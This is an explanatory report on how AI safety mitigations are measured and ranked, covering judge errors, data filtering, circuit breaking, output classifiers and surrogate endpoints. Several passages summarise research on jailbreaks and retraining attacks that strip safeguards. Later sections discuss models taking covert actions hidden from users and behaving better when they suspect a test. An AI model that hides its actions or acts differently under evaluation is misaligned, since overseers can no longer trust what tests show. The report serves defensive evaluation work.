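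*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, guessing would be right half the time. On the responses to unmodified requests in that sample, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 58% for Gemma, a larger model. The study's responses were harder to judge than average because another judge had already flagged them all as harmful. The judges would do better on a full set of responses, most of which are plain refusals, but an attack success rate depends heavily on the hard cases.

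The same paper corrected the success rates of several attack methods by multiplying each by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. On one model, the method with the highest success rate then fell to last place. This method generates a very large number of responses, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test defences, but it warns that some may make judging harder. One well-known defence trains a model to produce garbled text in response to unsafe requests. If a judge mistakes the garbled text for compliance, the judge's false positive rate will be higher for that defence than for one that trains the model to refuse politely, as in the example of defences A and B.

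Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case of this kind. Red-teamers noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of behaving safely, which two of their judges often misclassified as harmful. The judges rarely made this error on other models.

### What a second judge adds

A developer without human labels might check a ranking by repeating it with another judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this check on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to their request and vote for the better one. Five models from three companies judged the same pairs, and Han and Kim used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine AI systems that had written the answers.

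They compared each ranking with the voters' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the best judges' rankings differed from the voters' ranking in the order of two pairs, and the worst judge's ranking differed in the order of 15.

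The votes gave a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them. Both were wrong about the same pair, so checking one model against the other did not improve accuracy.

Requiring two judges to agree helped more when one judge was poor. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Luna and Haiku both reached, seven of eight were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. A developer without human votes couldn't tell which of these situations it was in, because two judges can agree when both are right or both are wrong.

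Collecting more verdicts didn't make up for a judge's poor match with the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair, while Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts per pair. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems less accurately than the best single judges did.

The study measured what voters preferred, not which answers were correct or safe, so a judge that ranks chatbots as voters do could still be bad at recognising a successful jailbreak. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.

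In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and one another's answers to general questions. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. One of these, the small Qwen 2.5, tied for first by its own scores but came last by the panel's average. With a single judge, the top model differed from the panel's choice 51% of the time. Rotating the questions among the five judges, which takes the same amount of scoring, reduced this to 20%.

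Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, because the panel's average contains it too. Better criteria may help more. Four of the five judges produced the same ranking on a mental health support benchmark with specific criteria. Similarly, Mu found that the two jailbreak judges closest to human labels both split the verdict into smaller questions.

### Quality or a taste in presentation

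Some developers ask a judge which of two responses is better and then try to correct for its known tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone can't support this correction. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge prefers response *a* to response *b* are

(θₐ − θ_b) + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*_b),

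where θ is a response's quality, *x* is a feature of its presentation and *c* is how much the judge likes that feature. Adding δ*x* to every response's quality and subtracting δ from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore fit any value of *c* equally well.

Suppose one defence adds a long warning to its responses, another does not, and the judge picks the responses with the warning 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. The warning may have no effect on the judge's choices, in which case the first defence is better by 1. Or the warning may add 2 to the log-odds, in which case the second defence is better by 1. Collecting more verdicts would make the 73% figure more precise but would not show which defence is better. In one test by Xu and colleagues, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*.

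Judges can respond strongly to tone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A fine-tune that only taught a model to apologise might therefore look like an effective defence.

Correcting for a presentation feature, such as length, relies on an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and format, which raised agreement with human judgments from 58% to 86% on pairs of answers chosen because the worse one looked more attractive. But on a set of machine-written summaries, where the longer ones tended to be better, a correction for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

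The developer could show the judge the same response with and without the warning. If the warning doesn't change how harmful the response is, any preference between the two versions must be a matter of taste, and the developer can use it to estimate *c*.

Another option is to get a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials with ten labels each, this rule never applied a correction where quality did depend on the feature. But the trials reused 60 sets of responses, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious: even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where the judge's preference was misleading.

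A judge's bias for or against whichever response comes first is easier to handle, because the developer can show each pair in both orders.

### Test format and scaffolding

The way a test presents its questions can also change the result. Gringras found that two models ranked in the opposite order on sycophancy when the question format changed. Gringras also tested whether measured safety changes when a model is run through a scaffold, which is software that calls a model one or more times to complete a task. The main study scored 60,112 responses from six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether they refused the right requests.

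On average, changing the question format affected safety scores more than most scaffolds did. Open questions gave higher safety scores than multiple-choice versions of the same items, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. A scaffold that let the model reason in steps and use simple tools lowered the average score by 0.8 points, as did one that added a critic. A scaffold that split each question into parts and combined the answers lowered it by 7.3 points.

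These averages conceal changes in the order of the models. The scores below are the percentages of safe responses across all four benchmarks:

| Model | No scaffold | Steps and tools | Critic | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
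| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Opus came first under every arrangement, but splitting the questions cut its lead from 12 points to 2 and moved Llama 4 from last place to second. The study's sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest averages, but its averages exclude sycophancy, the benchmark on which the other models scored worst. Ranking Gemini with the other models would therefore break the condition of conceptual coherence.

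On sycophancy alone, the leader changed when a scaffold was added. Without one, Opus resisted sycophancy 49.0% of the time and GPT-5.2 42.5%. When the scaffold split the questions, Opus fell to 32.2% and GPT-5.2 rose to 45.8%. The leader without a scaffold also depended on the questions used, with Opus ahead on the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions and GPT-5.2 ahead on the 70 that Gringras used to compare formats.

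Part of the loss from splitting came from the test itself, because the scaffold seldom passed the answer options on to the calls that handled each part. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The study didn't test added defences, so it can't show how often scaffolds change their ranking. A developer whose model runs inside an agent would still do well to test its defences there, since a ranking from single questions may not hold there.

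Results against a fixed set of attacks may also not hold against attackers who adapt. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that attack success rates of 0–1% on the first turn rose to 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds.

### Measuring the judge's errors under each defence

A measured success rate can't reveal how wrong the judge is. With a true positive rate of 90%, a measured rate of 14.8% means a true rate of 6% if the false positive rate is 10%, but 14.5% if it is 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. If the developer knows both error rates for a defence, it can recover the true success rate:

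α = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This gives (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 10%, for defence A and (14.8 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 6%, for defence B, which restores the right order.

The developer needs human labels to measure the error rates of automated judges. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teamers labelled 600 jailbreak attempts. The combined verdicts of three automated judges agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The false positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% for every other model.

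The misses varied more by subject, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. This variation could reverse the ranking of two defences that fail on different subjects. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time under one defence, always in biology, and 8% under another, always in cyberattacks. Ignoring false positives, the measured success rates would be 6.7% and 7.1%, so the worse defence would appear slightly better. An error rate averaged over all subjects wouldn't reveal the problem.

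A developer can also estimate the true success rate directly by labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses. Under defence B, the judge flags 14.8% of responses, and people would confirm about 36% of those as harmful. They would also find harm in about 0.7% of the rest. The estimate is

14.8% × 0.36 + 85.2% × 0.007,

which is about 6%. Labelling only the flagged responses would be cheaper, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so because harmful responses are rare among the unflagged ones. But that approach can't detect a defence that leaves the model just as harmful and merely makes the harm harder for the judge to recognise.

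The developer doesn't need many labels. Suppose it collects 2,000 independent responses under each defence and has people label 150 flagged and 300 unflagged responses from each. The estimated difference between A and B then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the developer will almost never get the order wrong. If people instead labelled 450 randomly chosen responses per defence and the developer ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the order would be wrong about 1.3% of the time. The labellers shouldn't know which defence produced a response, because their expectations could favour one defence.

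Comparing defences by attack success rate also requires a definition of success. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A chemist might count only responses whose instructions would work. If a defence removes dangerous knowledge from a model, the model may still try to comply but give instructions that fail, so the defence could rank last under the labellers' definition and first under the chemist's.

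## Data filters, safety fine-tunes and output classifiers: an order that depends on the threat

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before a model is trained, so that the model never learns dangerous facts it could reveal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares data filtering with safety fine-tunes applied after training. It focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

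The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed 6,178 terms typical of papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small language model rechecked the suspect documents and kept the harmless ones, which cut removals to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

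The team tested the models with a public benchmark of questions on biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless. Other models could answer 405 of the multiple-choice questions from the options alone, so the team also calculated scores that excluded those questions. In a harder version, the model rated each option separately, and the one it rated most likely counted as its answer. Guessing would score 25%.

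| Share of questions correct | All multiple-choice | Without guessable ones | Options rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters clearly reduced dangerous knowledge. Which one reduced it more depends on which questions are used, but the weak filter's lead in the second column is only seven questions out of 868 and could be chance.

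Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on exam questions. The models' scores rose by 2.1 and 2.0 points respectively, so any unfamiliarity with the format had lowered both scores about equally.

### How the order changes with the attack

The main alternative to filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested was circuit breaking, a fine-tune that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text but not of other text. They also tried a version with added adversarial training, which performed about as well overall.

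| Test | Which did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Options rated separately | Filtering, slightly |
| Sixteen solved examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Prompt optimised by computer to get answers | Filtering, on average |
| Further training on biothreat-related papers | Filtering, by a wide margin |
| Further training on Wikipedia articles | Filtering |
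| Passage containing the answer in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
| Further training and such a passage | Neither held |

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even extra training unrelated to biology soon disabled circuit breaking, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

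Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer with the right abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, while circuit breaking made models worse at using it. This threat may matter less than the others because, as the team points out, someone who can find the right passage could often just read it.

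A developer facing both threats has to estimate how much of the harm each would cause. Suppose filtering prevents 70% of the harm from people who retrain the model and 10% of the harm from people who supply documents, while circuit breaking prevents 10% and 60%. Filtering is then the better choice only if people who retrain the model would cause more than about 45% of the harm. A developer with no idea of that share couldn't choose between the two, even with precise estimates of all four effects.

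Filtering may also suit some kinds of harm better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. These models were only slightly harder than unfiltered ones to retrain for harmful behaviour, and much easier to mislead with examples in a prompt. The team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

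### Later tests of data filtering

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. They also tried two additions to document filtering. One was unlearning, a fine-tune that disrupts the model's handling of medical text after training. The other was suppression, which repeatedly pushes the model away from medical text during training. These are the results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters:

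| Method | Increase in error on medical questions | Increase in error on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning looks best before any tampering. Once an attacker can retrain the model, unlearning falls to third, and suppression takes about 14 times as much text to undo as unlearning does. Unlearning also does the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which the developer wants to keep. In the smallest of the four model sizes, the methods ranked in the same order before and after retraining, so a pilot study on a small model would not have revealed the reversal.

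Glarou and Jaggi's results support O'Brien and colleagues' view that fine-tunes applied after training are quickly undone. But training on 100,000 tokens also undid document filtering in their experiment, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. Part of the difference probably comes from how Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery. They counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model may pick up the style of such papers before it learns many facts.

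Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which uses the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. They showed that an attacker needs few resources to prepare a model so that it learns faster, without changing any of its answers. After 293 training steps, the unfiltered model answered 60.0% of new questions correctly and the strongly filtered one 45.3%. With the preparation, the filtered model reached 54.0% on new questions and matched the unfiltered model on the questions used for training. The team could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it learned less than the unprepared filtered one.

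Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance by itself. Their results don't rule out some resistance, since the prepared filtered model was still 6 points behind on new questions. But with only three runs of each, that gap could be due to chance, and 293 steps is a short attack compared with 10,000. The ranking of safeguards under retraining therefore also depends on the attacker's skill. In a different field, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that attackers could reverse filtering at relatively low cost.

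Most leading AI companies use some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). What they remove varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content, duplicates and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked. "Data filtering" covers several interventions, so a ranking that includes one of them doesn't apply to the others.

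### Classifiers outside the model

An output classifier is a separate model that reads an answer as the chatbot writes it and stops the answer if it looks harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains such classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, on jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

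Red-teamers had attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so ranking by that rate alone favours filters that block too much to be useful.

The team also used a sample of the red-teamers' requests to compare the classifiers with a safety fine-tune. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding a request classifier reduced it to 2%, and then adding an answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The fine-tune looks weak here partly because many red-teamers had reworded dangerous questions to seem harmless, and the sample contained few of the blunt requests that safety training is best at refusing.

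The order changes again for a model that anyone can download. Whoever runs the model can leave out the output classifiers, which then prevent nothing, so even a fragile safety fine-tune is more effective.

### When refusals and computing costs count

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an older pair of classifiers with three newer systems. The first uses one classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The second screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The third screens with a probe instead, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity, which needs almost no extra compute. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

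| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

The older pair uses less compute than the single classifier but has more refusals and more vulnerabilities. The probe system uses the least compute and has the fewest vulnerabilities, but ranks third on refusals.

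It is also uncertain whether the probe system is less vulnerable. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the probe system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage system. If the probe system were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would still find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The difference in compute is far too large for such problems to reverse.

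How much the probe system reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which would be a reduction of nearly 90%. Compared with the 0.073% for the older pair in their own table, the reduction is about a third.

To choose between mitigations that differ in this way, a developer has to put harm and refusals on one scale. Suppose the chatbot developer from the earlier examples gets 100 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones a day. The filter prevents 20 harmful answers and wrongly blocks 40 legitimate requests. The fine-tune prevents 15 and wrongly refuses 10. If the developer considers one harmful answer as bad as *w* wrongful refusals, the filter is better when

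20*w* − 40 > 15*w* − 10,

which means when *w* is above 6. If running the filter costs the developer as much as another 20 wrongful refusals, *w* has to be above 10. And if only ten of the day's requests are harmful, the filter prevents just 2 harmful answers and the fine-tune 1.5, but the wrongful refusals and running costs stay about the same, so *w* has to be above 100. A developer worried about biological weapons would easily pass that threshold, while one worried about mild insults might not.

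Once drawbacks are counted, some biases that previously had no effect on the order can change it. In the original case, with *w* = 10 and no running costs, the filter is worth 200 − 40 = 160 and the fine-tune 150 − 10 = 140. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the apparent benefits are halved but the refusals are not. The filter then seems to be worth 100 − 40 = 60 and the fine-tune 75 − 10 = 65, so the fine-tune wrongly comes first.

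### When a fine-tune changes how a model takes the test

A fine-tune can change how readily a model recognises a test, while an external filter doesn't, and this difference can decide a comparison between them. Suppose an AI agent takes covert actions, meaning actions it hides from its users, in 2% of tasks when it suspects a test and 12% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 20% of test tasks and never in real use. The measured rate is

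0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%.

A fine-tune then raises the share of tests the model recognises to 80% and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 4%, an apparent gain of 6 points, while the rate in real use stays at 12%. A filter that stops 30% of covert actions lowers the measured rate from 10% to 7% and the real rate from 12% to 8.4%. The fine-tune therefore ranks first on the test, although it doesn't reduce covert actions in real use. The test also underestimates the filter's effect, but by only 0.6 points, because the tests contain fewer covert actions for it to stop.

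OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research ran into this problem in their 2025 study of training models not to scheme. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the study's experiments showed that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less common. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the tests. Models also became more likely to mention being tested after reinforcement learning, including after a round meant only to improve their capabilities. A developer that compares a model before and after any large round of training could face the same bias.

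The evidence since then is mixed. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which such remarks had little effect on how open-weight models behaved, and another in which the remarks made a model refuse more often. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured influence of models' own values on their answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought someone was testing its limits. A fine-tune that made models more likely to suspect a test could therefore look better or worse than it is, depending on which kind of test they suspect.

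Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but also that it mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, so some of the improvement could come from the model recognising tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that a situation was fake. Some of these features had grown stronger during alignment training. With them suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

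Counting a model's remarks about tests doesn't measure the bias. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests is significant and not always put into words. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six open-weight models they studied, but that activity hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The number of answers counted as mentioning one also depended on the judge's instructions. Using a cautious four-point scale, the judge found signs of awareness in less than 1% of the Olmo 3 models' answers before fine-tuning and about 3% to 6% afterwards. Using a 100-point scale, it found them in 9% to 15% before and 57% to 67% afterwards. The rates differed greatly between the two scales, but rose after fine-tuning on both.

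The developer could add a statement to every prompt that this is a test, then rerun its comparison. If the original model's score moves close to the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tune's apparent advantage may come mostly from the fine-tuned model suspecting that it is being tested. The filter's result should change less, unless it relies on a probe, which uses the model's internal activity and so could also be affected. The opposite check, making a model believe that a test is real use, is harder.

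Fine-tuning can also make automated safety evaluations less reliable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers to safety questions, and that automated judges were unreliable on those answers.

### Why the two best mitigations may not be the best pair

Developers usually install several mitigations, and ranking them individually doesn't show which to combine. Suppose a developer tests three filters on 100 harmful requests. Filter A stops 60. Filter B stops 55, but A also stops all of those, so adding B to A stops no more requests. Filter C stops only 30, but A misses 25 of those, so A and C together stop 85.

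| Filters installed | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|
| A | 60 |
| B | 55 |
| C | 30 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 85 |

If the developer picks the two filters that are best individually, it stops no more requests than with A alone and has a regret of 25. Multiplying the filters' miss rates also puts the pairs in the wrong order, giving 82 stopped requests for A and B and 72 for A and C, because this calculation is only correct if the filters miss requests independently.

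Cunningham and colleagues found overlap of this kind among their classifiers. Adding the probe to their best classifier helped much more than adding a smaller classifier of the same type, which helped only modestly. The best classifier's verdicts were less closely correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. But the probe was also better than the smaller classifier on its own, so ranking the mitigations individually would have led to the right pair in this case.

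The effect of combining two filters also depends on how the developer connects them. If either filter can block an answer, the system stops more attacks but also wrongly refuses more requests. Having the second filter check only what the first flags reduces refusals, but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's newest system uses this second arrangement. Its probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses only 0.05% after the second check.

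Data filtering and circuit breaking fail against different attacks, so they work well together. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both were harder to attack than models with filtering alone when the prompt contained examples or the relevant passage. But no model in the study withstood a combined attack of further training followed by a prompt containing the answer.

Ten mitigations form more than 1,000 possible combinations, including 45 pairs. A developer doesn't have to test every combination of external filters separately. It can run each filter on the same stored exchanges, record which exchanges each one flags, and work out from that record what any combination would have stopped. A fine-tune changes the answers themselves, so the developer has to generate new answers with the fine-tuned model and run the filters on those. A filter that adds little to the original model may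 add a lot to the fine-tuned one if it catches what the fine-tune misses.

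## Heart drugs and AI codes: what regulators need besides a ranking

Comparisons of mitigations have so far mostly counted harmful answers or successful attacks, because developers can rarely count the resulting harm. Medical researchers call this kind of outcome a surrogate, meaning one that stands in for the outcome that matters and is easier to measure. Ranking mitigations by a surrogate can put them in the wrong order even when the surrogate is measured perfectly.

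### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with more of them are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many cardiologists expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how this reasoning led to the approval of such a drug. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) adds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening irregular rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. But doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats seemed benign. By 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to the manufacturers.

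The trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. It enrolled people who had at least six extra beats an hour and whose heart attack had happened between six days and two years earlier. According to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors at 27 centres first gave patients a drug openly, to find those who responded to it. The responders then got a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

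In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final counts, after an average of ten months, were:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
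| Total | 63 | 26 |

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death on the drugs was 2.5 times the risk on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in these same patients, so a ranking based on that surrogate would have wrongly put the drugs above placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of harm.

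The result applies to people like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied it to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### How a better surrogate can mean a worse outcome

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate helps people on average, but the treatment harms them on average. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce an invented example of a heart drug:

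| Patients | Heartbeat controlled without drug | Heartbeat controlled with drug | Survive if not controlled | Survive if controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a controlled heartbeat from 31% to 93%. Controlling every patient's heartbeat, rather than no one's, would raise survival by 30 percentage points. But the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%, because it mostly controls the heartbeat of patients who would have lived anyway, and some patients who need a controlled heartbeat to survive lose it when they take the drug.

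In this example the drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, but real drugs have other effects too. In *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Fleming and Powers (2012) think effects unrelated to suppressing extra beats probably caused the deaths in the arrhythmia trial.

They also describe a surrogate that put two useful treatments in the wrong order. In a Swedish trial of whooping cough vaccines, one from Aventis Pasteur cut cases by 85% and one from SmithKline Beecham cut them by 58%, but the SmithKline Beecham vaccine did better on two leading measures of antibodies. The most likely explanation is that the Aventis Pasteur vaccine also triggered immune responses that those measures didn't cover. A test of mitigations has the same weakness if it covers only one of the ways they prevent harm.

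### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, under which a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

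For the arrhythmia drugs, this would mean that patients with the same heartbeat die at the same rate whether they take a drug or a placebo.

A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't meet this standard. Fleming and Powers give the example of a drug trial in 1,233 people with kidney failure. At either dose, patients with more red blood cells died less often. The higher dose raised the red cell count but also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

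*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that checking them requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Fleming and Powers recommend pooling many trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Researchers did this for blood pressure, using trials with about 500,000 patients in total, and checked each class of drug separately. Blood pressure predicted a drug's effect on strokes very well but its effect on heart failure poorly.

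Yin and colleagues propose a condition that researchers can check without measuring the true outcome under the new treatment. It applies when the treatment works only through the surrogate. In the invented example, they could rule out the paradox if controlling the heartbeat raised survival by more than the sum of two shares:

- patients whose heartbeat the drug fails to control (7%)
- patients who have a controlled heartbeat and survive without the drug (30.2%).

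Controlling the heartbeat would therefore have to raise survival by more than 37.2 points, but it raises survival by only 30.1. So a researcher has to know the size of another effect even to be sure of the direction of the drug's effect.

### Which AI safety measures are surrogates

Most numbers that developers report about mitigations are surrogates for harm:

| Measure | Harm it stands in for | How it could mislead |
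|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harm by people who ask directly | The model refuses clumsy requests and answers expert ones |
| Attack success rate | Harm by people who use jailbreaks | Many "successful" answers are useless in practice |
| Score on a test of dangerous knowledge | Harm by people who remove the safeguards | Users supply the missing facts |
| Number of accounts flagged | Misuse in general | Abusers learn to look ordinary |

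A refusal rate can produce the paradox. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 harmful requests. Beginners send 9,000 of them and do harm with 1% of the answers they get. Experts send the other 1,000 and do harm with half of the answers they get. The chatbot answers 50% of the beginners' requests and 20% of the experts', which leads to 145 harmful acts. A fine-tune then teaches it to judge requests by how blunt they are, so it answers 10% of the beginners' requests and 40% of the experts'. The refusal rate rises from 53% to 87%, but harmful acts rise from 145 to 209.

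Prentice's criterion would require that users do the same amount of harm after a refusal, whichever mitigation caused the refusal. That may not hold when comparing a filter with fine-tuning. If the filter shows only an error message, users may try again, while an explanation from the fine-tuned model may persuade some of them to stop.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The paper also combined failure rates with estimates of how often people make the kinds of requests tested, and found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in the risk they pose.

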